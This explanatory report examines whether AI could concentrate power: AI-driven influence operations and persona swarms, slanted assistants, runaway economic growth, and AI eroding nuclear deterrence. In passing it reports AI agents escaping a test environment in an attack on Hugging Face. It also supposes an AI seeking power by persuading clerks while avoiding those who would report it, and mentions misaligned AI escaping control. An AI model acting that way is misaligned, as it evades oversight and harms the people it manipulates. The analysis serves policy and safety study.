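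AI developers can see some operations directly, because the operators use their models. In a June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media comments in several languages. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said that using AI had generally not won such operations more engagement. By 2026 some covert operations were holding text conversations with members of the public, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who cite an Anthropic threat report from September 2026 among other sources. If the experiments are a guide, conversations should be more effective than comments, provided people reply. The companies' reports probably miss the most careful operators, since a government can run a freely available model on its own computers.

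The best measurements of reach predate generative AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, according to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove some limits on its human staff, such as how much they could write and how quickly they could learn from failure.

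### Networks of AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older botnets are easier to detect because their accounts post similar things at similar times. A swarm could vary its style and join communities months before a campaign.

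A swarm would avoid some of the obstacles that chatbots face, because nobody has to agree to a 14-minute discussion. A person scrolling through a local group just notices that most of the neighbours seem to oppose the new clinic. People often take their cue from what others appear to think, and agreement among many apparently independent people looks like strong evidence, even if a single operator wrote all the posts. A swarm could also have an effect without changing anyone's opinion, by harassing a journalist or official until they withdrew from public life.

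The separate parts of such a system already exist. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on social media and decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Hundreds of agents also coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face, though they were not posing as citizens.

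There is still no good evidence that fully autonomous swarms are common. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, distinguishes them from networks of fake accounts that people direct with the help of AI. It concluded in October 2026 that nobody had yet proved that autonomous swarms were widely deployed. A successful swarm would be hard to notice, so the lack of proof is only moderately reassuring. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as possible, depending partly on how social media platforms respond. No experiment has yet measured how much a swarm changes opinion in a real community.

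Exposing a swarm of fake accounts might not undo the damage. Some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones. Platforms could look for coordinated behaviour without judging whether each post is true. But fake accounts can increase the activity that platforms sell to advertisers, which gives them less reason to remove the accounts.

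### Assistants that lean towards a government

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI assistants every week, so whoever controls the assistants does not have to buy their attention. A slight slant in the assistants' answers could reach people repeatedly while they were asking for help with something else. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, this could give power to AI companies, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Two rival campaigns with equal access to the same model might still get unequal help from it. A government could gain the same power by giving orders to the companies.

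China has required this kind of slant at home since 2023, when it ordered providers of public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Some of it reaches users abroad. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Because the US government is competing with China, tests by neutral researchers would carry more weight. American models can be slanted too. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found a left-wing slant in how language models discuss American politics, though a slant can come from training data without anyone intending it.

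A government can also try to influence AI assistants that it does not control. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has published the same articles on hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network mainly targets the software that gathers text for training AI. If developers do not filter the articles out, their models may repeat the claims to people who never visit the sites. This is evidence of an attempt to influence AI models, but it does not show how much the models' answers changed or whether users believed them.

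It is also unclear how years of using a slanted assistant would affect someone's opinions. The effects of many conversations might add up, or people might notice the slant and discount it. Where several assistants are available, users can switch away from one they distrust, so an obviously biased one will probably lose customers. But a slant in which facts an assistant mentions would be harder to notice than a refusal to answer.

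### Could an AI talk almost anyone into almost anything?

Present results don't support this claim. About half of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after facing the AI that beat the world champions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move initial opponents by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is a lot for one conversation but far from total control. The positions concerned ordinary policies, and people risked nothing by changing their minds. No experiment has tested whether an AI could persuade an officer to hand over a weapon or a banker to empty a vault.

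The results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment, the AI clearly outperformed professionals at getting people to give up money. But the most anyone could lose was £1, and many participants may have been glad to give to a children's charity, so the claim could still hold when the stakes are high.

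An AI seeking power might need to persuade only a few people, however, if they were in the right positions. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the clerks with access to some system would agree to an AI's request, 5% would report it, and the rest would ignore it. If the AI could approach 100 clerks, the chance that at least one would agree is about 95% (1 − 0.97^100). But if it approached them one at a time, the chance that one would agree before another reported it is only about 38% (3/(3 + 5)). A skilled manipulator would try to improve these odds by choosing clerks who were likely to agree and unlikely to talk. A report also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI failed to act on several early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

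## Could one country outgrow all the others?

A government with very capable AI might gain power over other countries without manipulating or attacking anyone, if the AI made its economy far larger than theirs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists higher growth and productive capacity as one of five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. AGI could also give a country more influence over the information that people around the world receive, and new military capabilities. But the country could lose power if the AI turned out to be badly misaligned or escaped control. The fifth way is political, since rapid change could weaken a society's cohesion.

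CNAS warns that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The AI would have to do specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and some of its abilities might never add to a country's power. For example, an AI that designs excellent cargo ships adds little to a country whose shipyards are already full.

### How AI could speed up growth

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. They can invest in more machines, but the number of workers grows slowly, and an extra machine adds little if nobody is free to run it. AI and robots could remove that limit. A country could spend part of its output on computers and robots, then spend part of what they produced on more of them. If 1,000 robots could build another 1,000 in a year, along with the mines and power stations they needed, there would be about a million after ten years.

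If a country produced 25% of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce 90% of world output after about 14 years. Its output would go from a third of everyone else's combined to nine times as much, a 27-fold rise in the ratio. The ratio would grow each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, so the number of years needed is ln(27)/ln(1.30/1.03).

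| Starting share | Leader's yearly growth | Yearly growth elsewhere | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 14 |
| 50% | 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 25% | 100% | 3% | 5 |
| 25% | 10% | 3% | 50 |
| 25% | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 41 |

China's economy grew nearly 10% a year for about three decades, and no large economy has sustained anything close to 30%. The result also depends on how quickly the rest of the world adopts the same technology. If everyone else also reached 30% growth after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 52%, or at about 35% if they needed only two years.

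### Forethought's argument

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson examines a case in which growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. He admits that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. In his simplified model, a country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and set k at 0.02. The larger one starts out growing at 4% a year and the smaller one at 2%. After 20 years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. After 24 years they are 50 and 1.9, a 26-fold lead. In year 25 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it must stop applying before then, as energy, land or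 materials run short.

This model treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than that of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could in principle form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

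He thinks the United States might get there by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America's share to about 70%. The estimate works if the factor of eight applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America a 73% share. Multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give an impossible 200%.

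America and its allies already produce more than half of world output. A bloc led by China could also reach that level, especially if building superintelligence required a huge industrial expansion. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale of production without a coalition. A country's ability to outgrow the rest may therefore depend on whether it and its allies can stay together.

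Countries that formed a bloc to outgrow the rest would have reason to fear that some of their allies would later do the same to them. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

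A country might also claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have vastly more energy than everyone else. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of output would get 60% of them. Its share would grow only if the first to arrive could shut out the others, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. But even without a larger share, the country could keep its advantage after its rivals had caught up in technology.

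He also thinks it unlikely but possible that a company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company had a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and started with $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would own $512 trillion after those nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which is roughly what he expects soon after AGI, it would own only about $1.7 trillion. He later added that the faster rate is more plausible if AI software has first rapidly improved itself.

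### What a year's lead is worth

When progress accelerates, a fixed lead in time becomes a proportionally larger lead in technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a century of progress compressed into a decade, which is ten times the former pace. At that pace, a country one year behind would lack what used to be ten years' worth of progress, rather than one.

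Faster progress would make a short lead matter more than it did in the past. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) considers a breakaway lead unlikely, partly because Chinese AI companies trail American ones by only months. He also points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-year lead would equal 40 years of progress at the old pace, roughly the gap between the air forces of 1945 and 1985. Even a three-month lead would equal two and a half years.

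Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether AI will ever reach a level that lets its owner dominate anyone one step behind. They argue that if AI improves gradually, then to dominate its competitors, a country might have to reach level 30 while they are still at level 15. That gap would be a 15-year lead if AI gained one level a year, but only an 18-month lead if it gained ten.

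These calculations may overstate how useful a lead is. A government with designs ten years ahead of its rival's would still have only one year to build the machines, and AI might speed up software research tenfold without doing the same for mining or construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect change to come much faster than human institutions can handle, which would hamper the leader's government as well as everyone else's. A follower can also shorten its delay. If it copies each advance within five weeks while research moves at ten times the old pace, it is behind by only about as much progress as used to take a year.

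### Trade and foreign supplies

No country makes everything that a growing AI economy needs. Companies in many countries contribute to advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leading country that produced more than half of world output before the break would still do so afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year, it would regain the lost output in about 19 months. At 3% growth, the recovery would take 37 years.

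He thinks a leader would be more likely to reduce its dependence gradually, or to bargain for better terms by threatening a break. But a break would probably hurt some countries more than others. A country that lost access to one essential machine might lose far more than its suppliers did. It might also need foreign machines to achieve the rapid growth that would let it do without them.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) argue that shortages of chips, electricity, water or skilled staff can each limit a country's AI. Even with plenty of chips, a country's AI stops growing when there isn't enough power to run them. They expect growth to be fast at first and then level off, though foreign supplies would delay the slowdown. Their model contains no numerical forecasts, so it cannot show whether growth would level off before or after one country had pulled far ahead.

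Trade also spreads the gains from AI across countries. Suppose American companies have the best AI but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

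However, the benefits of a factory may go to people in another country. British investors owned many of the railways in colonial India and took much of the profit. American companies might likewise buy factories abroad, or tell their AIs not to help foreign competitors copy new products. The German government could respond by restricting foreign ownership, but it would risk losing access to American AI.

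### Theft and copying

A competitor might steal a leading model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently prevent a capable state from doing this. They cite a five-level security scale, on which level five means withstanding a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to level four or five.

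Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of racing China to superintelligence, shares this worry. He writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American AI companies drastically improve their security. Theft could also help America catch up. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

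A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the owner's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many copies at the same speed. It would also have to steal repeatedly to keep up. If progress became ten times as fast, a model stolen six months after its completion would already be behind by what used to be five years of progress.

A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that spying will become much harder once AIs do the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and be able to sell them. The commenter also thinks that a country further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack, and that stopping AIs from leaking secrets would not be hard. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt the last claim, because agents that can escape from a test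 environment might also be able to send secrets out.

Competitors can also learn from what a leader sells or announces. In a method called distillation, they ask the leader's model many questions and train their own model on its answers. Davidson says that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that its performance rose as it did more computation per answer. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

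Chinese companies also develop their own techniques. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had found a way to reduce the computing power needed for attention, the step in which a model calculates which parts of a text are relevant to one another, and that other Chinese companies had adopted the method. Blocking theft and distillation would therefore slow these companies but not stop them.

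The country leading in AI could keep its best models and machines to itself, but its companies would lose foreign sales and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Excluding friendly democracies from trade would also offend many Americans. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is for America and its allies to extend their current controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make such an effort, using obedient AI to control the government and the economy.

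### Diminishing returns and slow adoption

The leading country may find each advance harder than the last. Suppose each step up in AI capability takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. A country with 100 times its rival's computing power would then be only two steps ahead. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports figures for May 2025 in which America had roughly five times China's computing power, which would put it 0.7 of a step ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that diminishing returns make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to advance it, but concede that AI could keep finding more efficient ways to train its successors. That might let a leader pull away even if each step would otherwise take more computing power.

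The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks how widely a country uses a technology matters more than who invents it. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the factories around the motors. Ding and Allan Dafoe studied such general-purpose technologies in 2023, and according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think countries are rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance.

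Slow adoption would limit economic growth as well. Imagine that 100 people produce a country's output, and AI makes 20 of them ten times faster. The same output would then take 82 people, so output per person would rise by only about 22%. If AI did the same for 90 people, the work would take 19, and output per person would rise more than fivefold. A country with slightly worse AI in most of its workplaces could therefore outgrow one with better AI in only a few.

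Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than reach AGI. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, also treats economic adoption and the development of AGI as separate races. It adds that a country benefits only to the extent that AI's gains exceed the harm from accidents and misuse, so adopting AI quickly but carelessly could be self-defeating.

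Businesses may adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies if it can do whole jobs. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the most out of electric motors, whereas an AI accountant could use the same software and email as the person it replaced. AI could also help redesign workplaces. But construction, permits and gaining customers' trust would still take time, and these delays could differ greatly between countries.

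Technologies that anyone can copy do not always spread evenly. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The gap widened even though Malians could in principle have used the same machines. Britain's income per person grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's, but the difference lasted for more than two centuries.

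### When a lead grows by itself

In a RAND study, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. The leader has better AI and uses it more widely. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology and expands its own use. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

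β × ρ > c × d

where β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, ρ how strongly better AI widens its use, and c and d the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both gaps would close at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows. With both at 0.1, it is 0.01 and the lead fades.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In 39–62%, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how fast investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two economies start out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to get that far ahead, roughly 30% against 3%. In 96% of these extreme cases, having better AI helped the leader improve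 its AI faster, as it would in an intelligence explosion. In almost all the others, the leader pulled ahead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's assumptions. Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Any value above zero means that a lead in quality reinforces itself, so more than 60% of the simulations had this effect built in from the start. Sytsma also assumed that AI can replace people in every kind of work and that it stays under control.

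The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower restricted the leader's access to computing power and its ability to expand, but only after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the extreme cases without self-improvement, but in only 6% of those with it.

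Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion could also prevent the leading state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because very fast progress makes loss of control over AI more likely. They add that a rival about to fall far behind might resort to sabotage. They consider none of these arguments conclusive, and claim only that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than supporters of a race suppose.

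Sytsma stresses that economic dominance would not by itself let a country compel others to obey. The American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

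## Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

North Korea can defy the United States because it could respond to an invasion by destroying cities. Its population is about 7% of America's and 2% of China's. James Fearon writes in Perry World House's 2025 volume that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. An invader used to have to defeat a country's army before it could reach the population. Nuclear missiles can reach the population without defeating the army first, so a country can lose every battle on the ground and still devastate the winner. Nobody can safely conquer a country with that ability, however far behind it is in wealth or technology.

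The fear that one state could rule the world therefore depends largely on whether AI could take away rival states' power to retaliate. In a 2025 commentary on LawAI's website, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib write that if it could, the leading state might soon be the only nuclear power, able to demand tribute from other countries or annex them. They are unsure whether AI could bring this about.

If rivals can still retaliate, Fearon expects crises between nuclear powers to keep working like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome. Leaders usually care most about their own territory and survival in power, so nuclear weapons protect those best and minor or distant interests much less well. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a state with a large lead in AI might still defeat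 any of the others in a conventional war, unless a nuclear ally was willing to risk nuclear war to defend it.

### The forces that can strike back

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It depends on how many weapons would survive the attack and reach their targets, so a small, well-hidden arsenal can deter better than a large one that is easy to hit. The United States divides its weapons between missiles in hardened silos, bombers and submarines. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry some missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. An attacker knows where the silos are but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Submarines and trucks are protected by being hard to find, since they are easy to destroy once located.

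Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined AI's effect on these forces in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast, they describe three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy all the defender's weapons before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also prevent the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. An attacker would probably combine these methods, so its missile defences would only have to stop the weapons the first strike missed.

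### Aschenbrenner's claim

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would bring complete military dominance, even over nuclear powers. He imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in under a decade. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if AI improved extremely fast.

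His main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. This is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Losing 31 tanks did little to weaken the coalition, whereas a state that attacked a nuclear power and failed to stop 31 warheads could lose 31 cities.

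Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted a reported 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. More than half were drones, which are much slower than ballistic missiles. Even a 99% success rate would not be enough in a nuclear war. If each of 300 nuclear warheads had a 1% chance of getting through, three would arrive on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5% (0.99^300).

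### Finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is vast and noisy. Modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect their wakes on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is one of the most detailed recent arguments that this could work. Pimpale expects large groups of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, which underwater drones would then follow. He admits that the lasers need clear weather and that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions.

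The submarines' owner could respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their navies can attack drones that come looking for them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine could still lose most of its large cities.

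AI would be more useful for finding mobile launchers, because satellites already collect more pictures than human analysts can study. The time since the last sighting is critical, because the area to search grows with the square of that time. A truck that can drive at 40 km/h in any direction could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres after seven and a half minutes, and within about 5,000 square kilometres after an hour. Defenders can use faster trucks, since doubling the speed quadruples the area. They can also use cheap methods such as decoys or netting over roads, so they don't need AI as good as the attacker's.

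### Ten hidden launchers

Suppose a country hides ten launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 60% chance of destroying all ten (0.95^10). With a 99% chance for each launcher, that rises to about 90%. The chance of destroying every launcher falls quickly as their number grows.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 10 destroyed | All of 50 destroyed | All of 100 destroyed |
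|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

In practice the outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because the attacker may use one system to track every launcher, and the defender may hide them all in the same way. In the extreme case, the system has a 95% chance of finding all ten launchers and a 5% chance of missing them all. On average, half a launcher still survives, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60% to 95%. If the attack fails, however, all ten survive instead of one or two. A country can guard against losing all its weapons at once by protecting them in several unrelated ways, as the United States does by keeping some in silos and others at sea.

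Correlated failures also make the odds harder to judge. An attacker might track launchers successfully for years without learning that its rival is saving a new jamming method for wartime. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has such a method, and that it would cut the chance of destroying each launcher from 99% to 50%. The attacker's chance of destroying every launcher then falls from about 90% to 81%, and if the rival does use the jamming, about five launchers would survive on average.

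Fearon's chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, centres on this kind of uncertainty. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. He does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The number of steps alone is weaker evidence than he suggests, since an attacker can build in backups and many steps may succeed or fail together. The lack of a realistic test is a bigger obstacle, because an AI cannot infer a countermeasure that has left no trace in its data, however well it reasons.

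The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that combining data from so many sensors while the enemy tries to deceive them may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Proofs that a problem is too hard to compute usually concern its hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation. But missing even one submarine would still be a disaster for the attacker.

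### How many survivors are enough?

Many academic strategists think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still ruin the attacker's country. American policy has long rested on a different view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Patell and Guest write in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a decisive strategic advantage would require the leader to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. How much harm a government would accept is a political question that could depend on who is in charge and what they stand to gain.

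China has about 600 warheads and may have around 1,500 by 2035. If a first strike destroyed 95% of 600 warheads, 30 would survive. If China launched all 30 and missile defences stopped 90% of them, three would get through on average. With 1,500 warheads and the same success rates, seven or eight would get through. A first strike and missile defences are much more powerful together than either is alone, but China could offset much of the attacker's gains by building more weapons.

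### Missile defence

A long-range missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the defence has to detect the launch, predict the path of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could speed up these decisions and help distinguish warheads from decoys. However, it would need good data on decoys, and rivals could stage misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy says that the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

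Pimpale thinks AI could make defence much more affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins the spending contest. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s by automating the intellectual work involved, even without better robots.

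By Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. He also expects production to become cheaper. For example, a device that helps satellites find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But part of the production cost is for physical work, such as welding and assembly, that software cannot do.

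Decoys could also cancel out the saving. Suppose each missile releases ten decoys that the defence cannot tell from the real warhead. Stopping the missile then takes 11 interceptors at $100,000 each, or $1.1 million, which is again more than the missile costs. This assumes the decoys cost very little. An AI that could identify them would give the advantage back to the defence.

A country facing a perfect missile shield could still try to deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon also suggests that countries might smuggle weapons into an enemy's territory in advance. That would be extremely dangerous, since an accident or a discovery could start the war that the weapons were meant to prevent.

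### Attacks on command systems

According to Winter-Levy, AI's most plausible route to defeating deterrence may be a cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders, because success depends less on building vast amounts of equipment. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also grants that superintelligence might produce a weapon that could disable an enemy's command systems. America's nuclear command network has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

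Fearon recommends disconnecting these systems from outside networks as far as possible and using printed tables of random codes for messages. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a company, but a nuclear command network would have far better protection. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the defender might mistake the test for the start of a war. Defenders will have AI too. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe early American work on using it to protect nuclear command systems.

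Cutting off a government's orders might not stop retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if an attack appears to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make retaliation possible even after its leaders had died. A cyberattack might therefore only delay a response, but even a short delay could help an attacker that was also hunting submarines and launchers.

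Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network. That ability is far beyond anything the persuasion experiments have shown.

### Can defenders adapt in time?

Most of these countermeasures take time, so the outcome depends on whether the leading state's AI improves faster than its rivals can respond. The United States became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. This shows that a nuclear power can neglect a weakness for years, although Winter-Levy says the tracking never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

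The rivals would probably notice thousands of new satellites or a fleet of underwater drones, and respond. They might not notice a program that found their launchers in pictures the leader was already collecting, so they would have no reason to change how they hid the launchers. This is one of the better arguments for Aschenbrenner's view. The leader's generals would still have to trust the program, plan an attack around it and persuade their government, which could take much longer than writing the software.

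Earlier predictions of this kind have not yet been followed by a successful first strike. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006, and again in 2023, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. The lack of an attack does not prove them wrong, because a government may have a good chance of success and still not want to try. However, they were considering gradual improvements in weapons and sensors, whereas an intelligence explosion would give defenders much less time to adapt.

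### Judging a superintelligence's abilities

Rendall and colleagues compare people debating this question to gorillas discussing humans. If they are right, no list of countermeasures can settle what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of deactivating every nuclear weapon remotely but doesn't explain how.

Some limits, however, would apply to any mind. If a commander chooses a hiding place by tossing a coin in private, no AI can deduce the choice until someone acts on it. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Geist and Alvin Moon look for other such limits in physics and the theory of computation. These limits make some of the proposed routes to defeating deterrence less likely to succeed, but they do not show that deterrence is safe. An AI might observe the truck after it has moved, or find a plan that does not require knowing where it is.

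If the gorilla comparison is right and people cannot judge what a superintelligence can do, a government that owns one cannot judge whether the AI's plan for a first strike would work. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to risk American cities on a claim that nobody could check in advance. A long record of correct predictions would increase his confidence, but the record would not include a first strike.

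Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could lower an attack's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, making leaders less reluctant to launch one. This would weaken the moral restraint on a first strike but not the fear of retaliation. Retaliation might not deter a misaligned AI acting on its own. Deterrence works by threatening something the opponent values, and an AI with no cities or population might accept a defeat that would destroy a government.

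On present evidence, a disarming strike against a large, well-hidden arsenal looks unlikely, though it might be possible if one country gained a very large lead very quickly. Patell and Guest are also doubtful, citing a forthcoming study by Coates that concludes the technical conditions for a decisive strategic advantage are unlikely to be met. Small arsenals are more vulnerable because an attacker has fewer weapons to find and fewer missiles to stop.

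### The fear of a first strike

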